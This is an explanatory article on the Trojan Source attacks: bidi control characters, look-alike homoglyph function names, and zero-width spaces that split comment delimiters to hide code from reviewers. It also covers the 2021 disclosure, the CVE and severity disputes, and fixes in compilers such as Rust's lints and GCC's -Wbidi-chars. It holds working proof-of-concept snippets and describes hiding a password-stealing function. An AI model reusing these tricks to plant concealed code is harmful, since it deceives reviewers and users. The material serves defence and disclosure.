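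In most of the languages tested, someone looking for misplaced control characters could search only comments and strings, because the compiler would reject them elsewhere. In C#, an attacker could also put them in a variable name and still have a working program, so the search would have to cover variable names too.

### Two functions named sayHello

Boucher and Anderson also tested a related attack with homoglyphs, which has its own identifier, CVE-2021-42694. It leaves the order of the text alone and gives two functions names that look the same. The C++ example, with the Cyrillic letter written as its code point, is:

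```
void sayHello() {
    std::cout << "Hello, World!\n";
}

void say<U+041D>ello() {
    std::cout << "Goodbye, World!\n";
}

int main() {
    say<U+041D>ello();
    return 0;
}
```

The Cyrillic letter en (U+041D) looks like a Latin H in most fonts, so both functions appear to be named `sayHello`. The program calls the second one and prints "Goodbye, World!" The day after the disclosure, a reader wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2021) that the Go version looked completely normal on GitHub. The reader could see the difference only after moving the mouse over the function names.

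In this demonstration the second function is in plain view, and a reviewer would ask why the program defines `sayHello` twice. In a real attack, the look-alike could be defined far from the code that calls it. The researchers' Trojan Source website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, describes an attacker who defines the look-alike in an upstream package and then calls it from the target's code. The target must import the package so that its functions can be called without a prefix. Boucher and Anderson use the example of `hashPassword`, a function that converts a password into a form that is safer to store. A look-alike could send the original password to the attacker and then return the correct result, so the program would appear to work normally.

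The attacker has to get two changes accepted, the function's definition and the call, whereas a reordering attack can need only one line. But the homoglyph attack does not depend on software that applies the bidirectional algorithm. It also works with variables and other names. Boucher and Anderson considered letters that look like digits especially dangerous.

The attack worked in ten of the twelve languages, all except assembly and Solidity. In C and C++, the result also depended on the compiler. Apple's clang compiled the examples, while GCC rejected them with an error about stray characters. A later development version, GCC 12, accepted the name when an engineer at Red Hat tested the C file, and the only warning was an experimental one that the engineer had added.

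Rust's compiler had a defence designed for this attack. It built the program but warned that the function name contained "mixed script confusables" and suggested checking whether the programmer had meant to use it. According to the Rust Security Response WG, this protection dates from Rust 1.53.0. The attack was impossible in earlier versions because they allowed only ASCII characters in names. Boucher and Anderson cited the warning as a precedent when they argued that compilers should also guard against bidi control characters.

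### Invisible characters in names and comments

Boucher and Anderson tried the same idea with invisible characters. An attacker might define a second version of a standard function, such as C's `printf`, with an invisible character in its name. A call that contained the same character would run the attacker's version, and both names would look the same even in a font that distinguishes Latin from Cyrillic letters.

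Nearly all the compilers rejected the name with an error, but Apple's clang 12.0.5 issued only a warning, and SQL and the zsh scripts accepted it. Boucher and Anderson concluded that the attack was unlikely to work in practice, although it might work against a compiler without this protection.

After the disclosure, Abdun Nihaal suggested a more effective use of invisible characters, which splits the two characters that end a comment. Boucher demonstrates it in Rust with a zero-width space (ZWSP). This is a shortened version, with one brace moved so that the stored program compiles:

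```
let is_admin = false;
/* begin admins only *<ZWSP>/
if is_admin {
    println!("You are an admin.");
}
/<ZWSP>* end admins only */
```

The screen shows two short comments with ordinary code between them. But the first comment does not end on its own line, because a zero-width space separates the asterisk from the slash. The comment continues to the intact `*/` at the bottom, so the code in between is not compiled. A zero-width space also splits the `/*` in the last line, because Rust allows nested comments. If that `/*` were intact, the compiler would need two endings and find only one.

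Boucher's example does little harm. The displayed program would print nothing because `is_admin` is false, and the real program prints nothing because the code is in a comment. An attacker could use the same method to remove a password check or a limit on payments. A line break ends the effect of a bidi control character, but a comment can span any number of lines, so this variant can remove a whole block of code. The variant also contains no bidi control characters, so a compiler that rejected all nine would still accept it.

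## Disclosure to the industry, July to November 2021

Boucher and Anderson had the idea for Trojan Source on 26 June 2021. The attack worked in almost every programming language they tried, and neither the most common editors nor the large code hosts warned about it. They chose coordinated disclosure, in which researchers describe a flaw privately to the makers of the affected software and keep it secret until an agreed date. This period of secrecy, called an embargo, gives the makers time to prepare a fix, and its end date puts some pressure on them to do so.

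### First reports and quick dismissals

Between 25 July and 4 August the two researchers sent a two-page summary of the attack, with suggested defences, to 13 companies and open-source organisations. Five took reports through an outside platform, four using HackerOne and one using BugCrowd. These platforms sort reports for client companies and pass on those within an agreed scope. They also handle bug bounties, the rewards many companies pay for private reports of flaws. The other eight ran their own channels, of which four were web forms, three required email encrypted with PGP, and one took ordinary email.

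The outside platforms often replied within hours but closed many of the reports just as quickly. According to Boucher, they concentrate on familiar flaws that are easy to demonstrate, such as a buffer overflow, where a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. Unlike these flaws, Trojan Source did not give an attacker control of a client's running systems, and it worked only if a person accepted the attacker's code. An engineer later told the researchers that clients define the scope themselves and struggle to do so, which is why reports of unfamiliar flaws tend to fail the first check.

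Anderson blamed the contracts for outsourced handling of bug reports. He told The CyberWire that a company pays a subcontractor to run the service and sets fixed rewards for particular kinds of bug, so the people who read the reports have no incentive to spend time on anything unusual. That can only be part of the explanation, because reports also stalled several times at companies that ran their own channels.

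Recipients could also disagree about who should act. Either a compiler or an editor can block the attack, so the makers of each could leave the work to the other. Oracle, for instance, replied that the report did not describe a bug in Java and that review tools should look for suspicious code.

### What moved recipients to act

When an outside platform dismissed a report, Boucher and Anderson used the discussion board to ask for a review by a full-time employee of the client company. They usually got one, and the employee typically decided that the report was relevant. At other companies, they responded to a dismissal by writing to people they already knew. They had the most success when their reports named specific products at risk.

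On 9 September the researchers asked for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an institute at Carnegie Mellon University that assists with disclosures and is backed by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CERT/CC accepted the case the same day and opened it on VINCE, a private message board where the researchers and the affected suppliers could talk to one another. Some recipients had asked for something like this. It also saved the researchers a good deal of work, since answering the first 13 recipients separately had been a full-time job for several weeks. Having a CERT/CC case also made the report more credible. According to the Rust Security Response WG's published timeline, the Rust project learned on 14 September that the embargo would end on 1 November.

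Companies usually pay no bounty for a flaw reported through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants the money does better to report to each paying company first and tell everyone else later. This leaves projects without bounties less time to prepare. Boucher and Anderson had written to several bounty programmes before they learned of the CERT/CC process.

Some open-source projects had no private channel for reporting security flaws. GCC, one of the most widely used C and C++ compilers, advertised none. The researchers found that the best way to reach such projects was through companies like Red Hat, which sell open-source operating systems and employ many of the people who write the software in them. Those employees can prepare a patch in private and release it on the day the flaw becomes public.

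On 18 October the attacks also received CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which are public identifiers for software flaws. Several of the recipients could issue these numbers, and the researchers had hoped that one of them would. None did, and Boucher suspects that companies did not want to attach their names to a flaw that affected the whole industry. The researchers therefore turned to MITRE, the organisation that sponsors the CVE programme and issues numbers when nobody else will. MITRE requires only a correctly formatted email and, as far as Boucher could tell, does not judge whether the flaw is real. Even so, recipients were clearly more attentive once the researchers had added the numbers to their existing conversations.

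The researchers also wrote that day to the distros list, a closed mailing list that at the time reached the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows an embargo of at most 14 days, so the limit expired on the planned publication day.

### Publication on 1 November

Two days before the embargo ended, Boucher and Anderson sent a draft of their paper to two security blogs and a technology news site. At midnight UTC on 1 November, 99 days after the first report, they launched a website with the paper and a link to the proofs of concept. The Rust project published its advisory, *CVE-2021-42574* (Albini, 2021), less than two minutes later. That afternoon, in *Trojan Source Attacks* (2021), Boucher told the oss-sec mailing list that the problem affected every compiler and interpreter that supports Unicode. But in their blog post of the same day, he and Anderson wrote that they had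 verified the attack in only eight languages and suspected that it would work in most others.

The website had 42,453 views in its first 48 hours. Anderson told The CyberWire that he and Boucher wanted as much publicity as possible, because an attacker could now target a company that used an unpatched language and unpatched editors. They hoped security managers would check which of their tools were still vulnerable.

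The publicity may have kept "Trojan Source" out of a conference. The paper had been submitted in August to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the papers they judge. The conference's chairs had given written permission to publish the attack on the agreed date. On 6 November the conference rejected the paper, and the reviewers gave the loss of anonymity through publicity as one reason. USENIX Security later accepted it.

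### Bounties and promised patches

Boucher and Anderson count 19 suppliers, all of which confirmed receiving the report. Nine committed to releasing a patch, a term that covers anything from a compiler that refuses to build the file to a website that displays a symbol in place of the hidden character. The two published accounts differ on whether the 19 include the suppliers that CERT/CC brought in. The 2023 paper counts three such suppliers in addition to the 19, while Boucher's thesis includes them in that total.

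Eleven suppliers had bounty programmes, and five of them paid bounties of $525, $1,337, $1,370, $3,000 and $5,000. The payments totalled $11,232, with a mean of $2,246.40 and a median of $1,370. All five suppliers were among the first 13 notified, and two of them had at first refused to pay.

The researchers went on to write a separate paper about the disclosure, *Talking Trojan* (2022). They treated it as a natural experiment, because the same flaw had reached many organisations at about the same time and in similar forms. This allowed them to compare companies with non-profit projects, and organisations that handled reports themselves with those that paid someone else to do it. Boucher's thesis gives two correlations for the 19 suppliers, on the usual scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

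| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Having a bounty programme and using an outside platform | 0.65 |
| Being a company and paying a bounty | 0.46 |

With only 19 suppliers, the second figure is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also unsurprising, since volunteer projects rarely have money for rewards. Neither figure measures how well the outside platforms performed, and the evidence on that is the researchers' own account of what happened to their reports.

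*Talking Trojan* also compares this disclosure with the one for *Bad Characters*, the earlier attack on language-processing models. The researchers had disclosed that attack by writing to contacts at the affected companies, because they did not expect any bounty programme to accept a flaw in a machine-learning system. Boucher reports that more than two years later almost nothing had changed, except that Google Translate had become resistant to homoglyphs and invisible characters, though not to bidi control characters. Boucher suggests that this was because retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than people who build operating systems, and the press had shown much less interest. The two disclosures differed in too many ways to show which of these reasons mattered most.

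*Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog run by Cambridge security researchers, criticises suppliers for each wanting reports in a different form and argues that bounties work against coordinated disclosure. Its main proposal is that bounty programmes should also reward flaws that researchers report through a shared channel such as CERT/CC.

### Searches for earlier attacks

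Before publication, Boucher and Anderson looked for earlier uses of the attack. They wrote a search pattern for unterminated bidi control characters in comments and strings. GitHub ran it on all the public commits (recorded changes to a repository) it had received from January to mid-October 2021, excluding markup languages. The pattern matched 7,444 of more than a billion commits. These led to 2,096 different files that were still in public repositories that October.

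False positives made up 98.8% of the results. They included file paths that began with a left-to-right embedding, malformed strings in right-to-left languages, and message templates for translated software. The researchers suspect that most came from programming tools that insert a control character to fix the direction of text but don't close it.

The remaining 1.2% would be about 25 of the files, or 89 of the commits if the percentage refers to those. It contained four kinds of material:

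- Slither, the smart-contract scanner, contained an example of swapped arguments to go with its check for overrides.
- Several JavaScript programs used bidi control characters to make their code harder to read. Companies often scramble JavaScript in this way because it runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can look at it, so the purpose need not be malicious.
- Several programs generated misleading file names of the kind that spammers had used since at least 2010.
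- Two recipients of the confidential report had tried out the technique in public before the embargo ended.

Boucher and Anderson think an automatic check for these characters is viable despite a 98.8% share of false positives, and the data support them. The share is so high because real attacks were so rare, and a code host that flagged the same pattern would still have interrupted almost nobody. Programmers who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic would see more warnings than others.

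The search covered less than ten months of public commits, and the researchers could examine only files that still existed. The search pattern could not match homoglyphs, zero-width spaces, or lines that Arabic letters reorder without control characters.

On 17 October, the Rust project searched every version of every package, or crate, ever published on crates.io, Rust's package registry. The search was limited to Rust packages but looked for any bidi control characters, whether or not they were closed. Only five crates contained any, and none of the uses was malicious. Together with the earlier search, this makes it unlikely that the bidi attack was widely used in public code before November 2021, but it doesn't rule out a few careful attacks or attacks on private code.

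### The dispute over the CVE records

A CVE record normally names a product. Boucher and Anderson asked MITRE to issue theirs against the Unicode specification instead, hoping this would make recipients take notice. The first version of the record for the bidirectional-text attack placed the problem "in the Bidirectional Algorithm in the Unicode Specification through 14.0". The record for the homoglyph attack attributed the problem to the specification's character definitions. It is reproduced as *CVE-2021-42694* in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US government collects CVE records and adds its own analysis.

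The Unicode Consortium objected, and on 12 May 2022 a "disputed" label and the Consortium's own account appeared in the record for the bidi attack, according to the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-42574*. The Consortium's account follows the original text, which remains in the record. It says the issue lies "in the nature of international text" and can affect any application that supports Unicode, in all versions of the standard. The Consortium adds that it had already documented this class of problem, and that the bidirectional algorithm lets applications adjust the display of program text to prevent it. NVD's *CVE-2021-42574* gives the account in full.

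The Consortium has the better case on the technical point. The words "through 14.0" wrongly suggest that a later version could remove the flaw. Unicode cannot stop Hebrew from running right to left, and the Arabic example in the 2017 Go discussion needed no control characters. The Rust project seems to have had second thoughts. It described the issue as a vulnerability in the Unicode specification in the advisory that Albini sent to the mailing list, but it changed this on its blog to an issue with how source code "may be rendered in certain contexts". Red Hat's *CVE-2021-42574* similarly attributes the flaw to the way development tools implement Unicode.

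The choice also affects companies that use NVD's lists of affected products to check their installed software. The list for this flaw, as GCVE (2021) reproduces it, contains Unicode itself, three versions of the Fedora operating system and a storage product called StarWind Virtual SAN. It contains no compiler, editor or code host, so a company that relied on it would not learn that its Java compiler accepted the attack. The entry for Unicode also excludes version 14.0, although the description includes it.

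### What the severity ratings measure

NVD rates flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). On 2 November 2021 it gave the bidi attack 9.8, a score typical of flaws that let anyone take over a system through the network without help from the victim. Two weeks later it lowered the score to 8.3. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021) lists the components of the new score:

| Component | Value | Meaning for this attack |
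|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work from anywhere |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account on the victim's system |
| Attack complexity | High | Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control |
| User interaction | Required | Someone has to accept the code |
| Scope | Changed | The damage extends beyond the flawed component |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High for all three | The planted code could read, change or disable everything it reaches |

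The first four rows give an exploitability score of 1.6 out of a possible 3.9, and the last row gives an impact score of 6.0, the maximum. When the scope changes, CVSS adds the two, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place: 1.08 × (1.6 + 6.0) = 8.208, which becomes 8.3. The score is therefore high because of the impact a successful attack could have, and it does not account for how often anyone will try one.

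Red Hat's bulletin, *RHSB-2021-007 Trojan source attacks (CVE-2021-42574,CVE-2021-42694)* (2021), gives both attacks a lower rating of moderate. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-42694* explains the rating for the homoglyph attack by noting that it relies on deceiving a person and does not exploit a technical flaw in the software. CVSS lowers a score only modestly for reliance on deception.

Debian, a Linux distribution, gives CVE-2021-42574 its lowest rating, "unimportant", and notes that the security impact is negligible. The rating reflects how urgently a single package, the Rust compiler, needs fixing. An old version of the compiler is no easier to break into than a new one and only lacks a warning. Debian left the old version in one of its releases, but Ubuntu, which derives from Debian, supplied a newer compiler for two of its releases. NVD's score of 8.3 is for the attack itself, whereas Debian's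 rating is for one program that could help prevent it, so the two do not conflict.

The GCVE record includes two further assessments that address exploitation. In June 2024 CISA noted that proof-of-concept code existed, that attackers could not automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control of the affected software. It did not rate the flaw as actively exploited, which is a separate value on its scale. On 5 June 2026 EPSS, a statistical model, estimated a 25% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within the next 30 days, higher than for 96% of the flaws it covers. That estimate is based on data about many flaws and does not mean that anyone had observed a Trojan Source attack.

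## What compilers and language teams did, from November 2021

Compiler makers had up to 99 days to prepare for the publication of Trojan Source, and they disagreed about how to respond. On 1 November 2021, the Rust project released a compiler that rejects source files containing bidi control characters. The same day, Russ Cox, the Go developer who had put karalabe's 2017 proposal on hold, published an essay arguing that compilers should not change.

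### The case against compiler fixes

In *On “Trojan Source” Attacks*, Cox disputes Boucher and Anderson's claims that the attack is new, that reviewers cannot perceive it directly, that it is an immediate threat, and that compilers should block it.

Cox answers the first claim by pointing to the earlier reports in Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby. Cox considers the second true only in a trivial sense, because nobody perceives any program directly. A stored program is a set of electrical charges or magnetised particles, and people read it through software that turns these into a pattern of lights. Programmers control that software and can make it show hidden characters. Cox also notes that any editor that colours comments differently from code would expose the paper's examples.

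The attack assumes a project that accepts changes from people it has no reason to trust, which not every project does. Cox thinks the projects that do usually review changes too carelessly for an attacker to need invisible characters. His example is event-stream, a JavaScript package that an attacker took over by deceiving people. The attacker put the malicious code only in a minified file, which is compressed and hard to read. The developers of Copay, an app that used the package, missed it when they updated. An attacker with that much freedom could also plant a subtle flaw that looks like an honest mistake, while bidi control characters around a security check would be much harder to explain as one.

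Cox's main argument against compiler fixes is that many other programs also act on text files that allow comments or quoted strings. Such programs include assemblers, build tools and software that reads configuration files. For example, that day's Rust release made the compiler reject the characters, but Cox could see no matching update to Cargo, the tool that builds Rust packages. An attacker could therefore probably use the same trick in `Cargo.toml`, which lists a package's dependencies and build settings. Cox names ten such build files, including `Makefile`, `Dockerfile` and `package.json`, and adds that there are many more. Changing every program that reads one of them would be an unbounded amount of work.

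Even then, look-alike characters would remain. Cox also fears that a compiler check would give programmers a false sense of security, since no compiler can determine in general whether code is good or bad.

Cox would instead change how editors and review tools display code. Most projects use one review tool and a few common editors, so this would mean fixing far fewer programs. A warning in a review tool can also cover every kind of text file and more kinds of suspicious Unicode. Cox sees careful review of code and dependencies as the lasting remedy, and thought the publicity around Trojan Source was drawing attention away from it.

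The essay ends with an older attack that Cox considers a truly invisible vulnerability. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to programs it builds. It also adds the code for doing this to each new copy of itself, so no source file contains a trace. Thompson told Cox in 2013 that the compiler was real and that people had used it. A bug made it one byte longer each time it rebuilt itself, and eventually someone noticed.

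### The case for compiler fixes

In the 2023 version of their paper, Boucher and Anderson accept that Trojan Source is strictly a matter for the language, not the compiler. They also set out the case against compiler defences, which is that a compiler's job is to compile and that separate lint tools should look for suspicious code so that compilers stay fast. But a defence in the compiler protects everyone who builds the code, including people who have never heard of the attack.

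Most C compilers, including GCC and clang, warn by default whenever a program uses `gets`, a function that reads input without checking whether it fits in the memory set aside for it. Boucher and Anderson cite this as a precedent and see no reason to treat dangerous control characters differently.

The simplest defence that "Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" proposes is to ban bidi control characters from source code. A program that needs one in its output can produce it from a visible escape sequence such as `\u202E`. Because a total ban would also block legitimate uses in comments, the paper recommends banning only unterminated controls. A control that is closed before its comment or string ends cannot disturb the code outside. The paper recommends turning the defence on by default, with a dedicated option to turn it off. The Trojan Source website also calls for language specifications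 to ban unterminated controls.

Their tests also weaken Cox's point about coloured comments. Some attacks produced strange colours, but only in some editors. An attacker who knows what software a company uses could try several variants and choose one that looks normal in it.

Programmers had already made several of these arguments in the 2017 Go discussion. karalabe pointed out that projects include other people's packages, and that nobody has time to read every line of them. One change to the language would protect all Go programmers without requiring them to learn about the problem or switch tools. An opponent replied that an attacker could use a shell script or a Makefile in the same repository instead, which is close to Cox's later argument. Another participant observed that a lint tool helps only people who know about it and run it, and suggested putting the check in `go vet` and having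 `go test` run it automatically.

Cox is right that compiler fixes leave gaps, but so do display fixes. A warning on a code host does not help someone who pastes a snippet from a website into an editor that doesn't show the control characters. Projects can use both kinds of fix, and for most languages a compiler check seems unlikely to disrupt much existing code. The Rust project had searched every published package and found bidi control characters in only five.

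Cox's argument about the threat is stronger. The event-stream attacker needed no Unicode, and neither the Rust project nor GitHub found a real Trojan Source attack in their searches before publication. But the argument applies least to projects with careful reviewers. The reviewers who caught the single `=` in an operating system kernel were reading closely, which they could not have relied on if the screen had shown them a different line.

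### Rust rejects the characters

Rust 1.56.1 added two lints, one for string literals and one for comments, that detect all nine bidi control characters, whether or not a control is closed. Both are "deny by default", so the compiler refuses to build a program that contains a match unless the programmer changes the setting. The Rust Security Response WG said the issue was not a flaw in the compiler and called the lints a proactive measure.

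Rust's error message suggests an escape sequence to replace each character. This works in strings, where the compiler turns the escape back into the character. In a comment, the escape remains visible text and doesn't affect text order, so a programmer who writes comments in Hebrew and needs an embedding or isolate has to do without it or turn the lint off. The two directional marks are not on Rust's list, so programmers can still use them to move a misplaced punctuation mark.

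Rust's advisory also partly addresses the `Cargo.toml` objection. It recommends that projects that have source files in other languages or cannot upgrade the compiler regularly search their repositories and dependencies for the nine code points. This is sensible advice, but unlike a compiler check, it depends on each project to act.

### How GCC tracks open controls

GCC's developers also wrote that this was "not a compiler bug", and they too added a defence, a warning called `-Wbidi-chars` in GCC 12 for C, C++ and two related languages. Marek Polacek opened the public bug record on the afternoon of 1 November with a patch already written. According to Polacek's record, the version added to GCC on 17 November was originally dated 6 October, during the embargo.

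GCC does not count opening and closing characters. It keeps a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes entries at the end. The rules in Polacek's *libcpp* (2021), the patch as sent for review, follow those of the bidirectional algorithm:

- An embedding or override (LRE, RLE, LRO or RLO) adds an entry that a PDF can close.
- An isolate (LRI, RLI or FSI) adds an entry that a PDI can close.
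- A PDF removes the last entry if that entry is an embedding or override, and otherwise does nothing.
- A PDI removes the most recent isolate, along with any embedding or override opened inside it.
- When a comment, string, character constant or name ends, GCC warns if the stack still has entries, and then empties it.

One of Polacek's test cases shows why counting openers and closers would not be enough. The sequence RLE LRI PDF PDI has two of each, but the PDF does nothing because it cannot close an embedding that lies outside the isolate. The PDI then closes only the isolate, so the RLE is still open at the end of the comment and GCC warns.

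The first line of the C attack, which appears to test `isAdmin`, is stored like this:

```
/*<RLO> } <LRI>if (isAdmin)<PDI> <LRI> begin admins only */
```

GCC processes it from left to right in logical order:

| GCC reads | Controls open afterwards |
|---|---|
| `/*` | None |
| RLO | RLO |
| `}` with its spaces | RLO |
| LRI | RLO, LRI |
| `if (isAdmin)` | RLO, LRI |
| PDI | RLO |
| A space, then LRI | RLO, LRI |
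| `begin admins only` | RLO, LRI |
| `*/` | RLO, LRI, so GCC warns |

The PDI closes the isolate around the fake test. The two controls that move the code on the screen, the override and the second isolate, are still open when the comment ends. The line that appears to contain the closing brace also has an override and an isolate open at its `*/`, so it produces a second warning. The early-return attack leaves one RLI open at the end of its comment. In the stretched-string attack, the open controls are inside a string, and GCC finds them when it reaches the closing quotation mark.

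David Malcolm, who reviewed the patch, asked about multi-line comments. The bidirectional algorithm works line by line, so a control character that opens on the first line of a comment affects that line even if it is closed on the third. Polacek added more tests and replied that the patch handled this because it also checks the stack at every line break.

The check takes little time on ordinary code. All nine characters begin with the byte E2 in UTF-8, so GCC examines the next two bytes only after it finds an E2, which never appears in an ASCII file.

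### Levels and readable warnings

The option has three basic settings:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-Wbidi-chars=none` | No warning |
| `-Wbidi-chars=unpaired` (the default) | Warns about controls still open at the end of a comment, string, character constant, name or line |
| `-Wbidi-chars=any` | Warns about any use of bidi control characters |

With the `any` setting, GCC gives five warnings for the C attack, one for each character that opens a stretch of text. The first version ignored the two directional marks. Malcolm imagined ways someone might abuse them and asked for GCC to warn about them too. Polacek added them only to `any`, because nothing closes a directional mark and so it can't be described as unpaired.

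The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, chose GCC's strict setting, `any`, in November 2024. In the discussion of that change, *build* (2024), a developer tested `any` on a comment containing a right-to-left override and the pop directional formatting character that closes it. The setting produced a warning, whereas GCC's default accepts such a comment. Another developer noted that a guide to secure compiler options for C and C++ recommends the option. Neither setting detects a line that ordinary Arabic letters reorder on screen without control characters.

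The first version of the warning had an awkward flaw. GCC prints the line that caused a warning, so it printed the bidi control characters too, and the terminal reordered the text. Malcolm, writing for Red Hat, recalled having trouble understanding the early results because of the very trick they reported. Malcolm's solution was to mark warnings about text encoding and have GCC print every non-ASCII character in them as a code point:

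```
/*<U+202E> } <U+2066>if (isAdmin)<U+2069> <U+2066> begin admins only */
```

The printed line is now pure ASCII, so its visual order matches its logical order, and the reader can see that the `if` is inside the comment. Another of Malcolm's changes underlines and names each open control and marks where the comment ends. A further option prints bytes instead of code points, so the override appears as `<e2><80><ae>`.

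### The LibreOffice build failure

In January 2022 Stephan Bergmann reported that the new warning had stopped LibreOffice, a free office suite, from building with the development version of GCC. The program puts some of its text together in pieces, with lines like this one:

```
aText = u"\u202D" + aText;
```

The string on the right contains an unclosed left-to-right override, so GCC reported an unpaired control character even though the programmer had done nothing wrong.

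Polacek's first version of the warning checked escape sequences, such as `\u202D` for an override, in the same way as the characters themselves. But an editor normally displays `\u202D` as six ordinary characters, which cannot reorder text. The warning also discouraged the use of escapes, which Rust's error messages and Boucher and Anderson recommend as the safe alternative to the raw characters.

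In GCC's *-Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs* (2022), the discussion of the report, Jakub Jelinek proposed either to drop the check on escapes altogether or to move it to a stricter level. The final change, which Polacek (2022), in *-Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs*, describes, is close to the second idea. GCC ignores escapes unless the programmer adds `ucn` to the setting, as in `-Wbidi-chars=any,ucn`. ("UCN" stands for universal character name, the C term for these escapes.)

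Polacek kept the option partly because escapes in one program can become real control characters in another program that it generates. Ate Eskola had demonstrated this a week after the disclosure with D, a language related to C++ (Eskola 2021, in *SECURITY*). Eskola's short program contains visible escapes and writes a Trojan Source attack to a new file. On the screen, the new program seems to enter a dangerous loop only if a safe mode is off, but it always enters the loop, which creates endless copies of the program.

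### LLVM puts its checks in a separate tool

The other major C and C++ compiler, Clang, belongs to the LLVM project. LLVM's security group received the report before publication and agreed that the problem was "more of a display issue" than a compiler one. But it thought a check for each of the paper's attacks could do no harm, according to the LLVM Project's *New passes in clang-tidy to detect (some) Trojan Source*. The developers put the checks in clang-tidy, a separate program that looks for bugs, security flaws and breaches of coding style, so programmers who run only Clang don't get them.

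The first check looks for unterminated controls in comments and strings, much like GCC's default. The second covers a case that `-Wbidi-chars` ignores, in which a variable name consists of Hebrew or Arabic letters. In this example, A stands for the Hebrew letter aleph (U+05D0) and G for gimel (U+05D2):

```
Stored:     int A = G;
Displayed:  int G = A;
```

The compiler creates a variable named aleph and gives it the value of gimel. The assignment looks reversed on the screen because the equals sign has a right-to-left letter on each side, and the bidirectional algorithm reverses all three together. The LLVM post mistakenly names gimel as the variable that receives the value. The check warns about names with right-to-left letters, which is useful against deliberate tricks but unwelcome to a programmer who wants Hebrew names. The third check is for look-alike names.

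LLVM's developers say they chose clang-tidy to limit parsing time, since every check inside a compiler slows down every build. Boucher and Anderson also report that LLVM avoided compiler warnings for performance reasons. GCC's design suggests that speed is a weak reason to leave out the first check, because a compiler can skip nearly all of the work until it meets an E2 byte. Speed is a better reason to leave out the third check, which has to compare names across a whole program.

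### Checks for look-alike names

Rust had warned about mixed scripts since version 1.53.0, so its developers added no new check for lookalike names in November 2021. LLVM and GCC developers tried to detect pairs of names that look the same.

Clang-tidy's *misc-confusable-identifiers* check compares names using the Unicode Consortium's published list of confusable characters. Its documentation gives the example of two variables called `fo`, one of which starts with a mathematical bold f (U+1D41F). Both characters are forms of the Latin letter f, and they look different in many fonts, but a hurried reader could still confuse them. The documentation cites CVE-2021-42574, which is the number for the bidi attack, although the homoglyph attack has its own.

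Malcolm wrote a similar prototype for GCC. For the C version of the `sayHello` example, it reported that the two function names, one of which contained a Cyrillic letter, were confusable, and it gave the location of both. A small bug made it underline `void` instead of the function name. Malcolm could not decide when the compiler should warn, and the prototype missed the deadline for new features in GCC 12.

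Compilers could warn about every pair of confusable names in a program, but this could in effect force C programmers to avoid single Greek or Cyrillic letters as variable names. C programs include header files, which declare the functions and variables of other software, so a typical program contains many names its author didn't choose. Many single letters have look-alikes in other alphabets, and a programmer who used a Greek or Cyrillic one could get a warning because some header used the similar Latin letter.

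The alternative was to compare only names in the same scope, the part of a program in which a name is valid. This would produce fewer false alarms, but Malcolm was unsure whether it would catch every misuse. For example, an attacker could add a local variable to a function and give it the same name as a global variable, `limit`, but with a Cyrillic і. The check would not compare the two names because they are in different scopes, but a reader of the function would mistake one for the other.

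The check for unterminated controls doesn't have this difficulty, because the compiler needs only a single line to perform it. Malcolm also acknowledged that he probably has an Anglocentric bias, since he writes code only in ASCII. GCC's own source code uses non-ASCII characters only in comments, mostly for contributors' names, so it is a poor guide to what programmers elsewhere need.

### Python, Java and Go leave it to other tools

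Python's developers decided against a change on the day of the disclosure. Petr Viktorin told a Python mailing list that this was not a bug in the language. As far as Viktorin knew, Python's security team had reviewed the report and concluded that editors, code hosts and tools that display changes should deal with it. Viktorin agreed and compared the attack to other cases in which Python reads a line differently from a person who is not an expert:

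```
if a or b == 'yes':
```

A beginner may think that `a or b == 'yes'` tests whether either variable equals `yes`, but Python tests whether `a` has any non-empty value or `b` equals `yes`. The comparison with Trojan Source is limited, because an expert can read this line correctly but can't see a hidden override in an editor that doesn't show it.

The disclosure also prompted a longer Python Enhancement Proposal on Unicode and security. It says solutions should come from editors, review tools, individual projects' rules and greater awareness among programmers. It deliberately recommends no particular measure and is instead a list of things to keep in mind.

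Like Python's team, the Java team said that editors should handle the problem. Jan Lahoda, a developer, nevertheless filed a request titled *javac could produce a warning for suspicious uses of bi-directional Unicode control*, which asks the Java compiler to warn about bidi control characters only where they could make code display in a surprising way. The request lists Java 18 and 19, is assigned to Lahoda and has the status "unresolved", with no version chosen for a fix.

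Go never formally rejected karalabe's proposal, which was still on hold at the time of the disclosure. On 1 November 2021 two people commented on the news in the proposal's discussion, and the project locked the discussion a day later. The disclosure did not change Cox's mind. Cox's essay explains why, but it argues specifically against compiler fixes and is compatible with a check in `go vet`, which Cox had favoured in 2017.

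On the day of the disclosure, Steven Danna proposed a lint for CockroachDB, a database written in Go, that forbids directional formatting characters in its source code. Danna wrote that the code review tool would ideally highlight them instead, because some files might have a legitimate use for them. This is Cox's position in principle, but the project still needed its own check.

### Other languages

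D's developers took almost a year to follow Rust. Eskola filed the report on 8 November 2021 with the highest severity, "blocker", and eventually wrote the fix, which forbids bidi control characters. It went into the stable compiler on 28 October 2022.

Haskell's main compiler, GHC, warns about all nine bidirectional control characters, whether or not they are closed. The original request, Haskell's *Throw error when Unicode control character is encountered in source file*, was for an error, but the developers chose a warning. Haskell's *Bidirectional formatting warning [GHC-03272]* explains that some editors display such text misleadingly because support for bidirectional text is inconsistent. GHC 9.12 includes the warning in its standard set.

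In a discussion on the repository for Scala, a language that runs on the same platform as Java, a reviewer proposed that the language specification forbid the nine bidirectional control characters anywhere in a source file. Strings and character constants could still use escapes for them. This rule would go further than Boucher and Anderson's request, which concerned only unterminated controls. Unicode's guidance separates the rules for language specifications from its advice on compiler warnings and lint checks.

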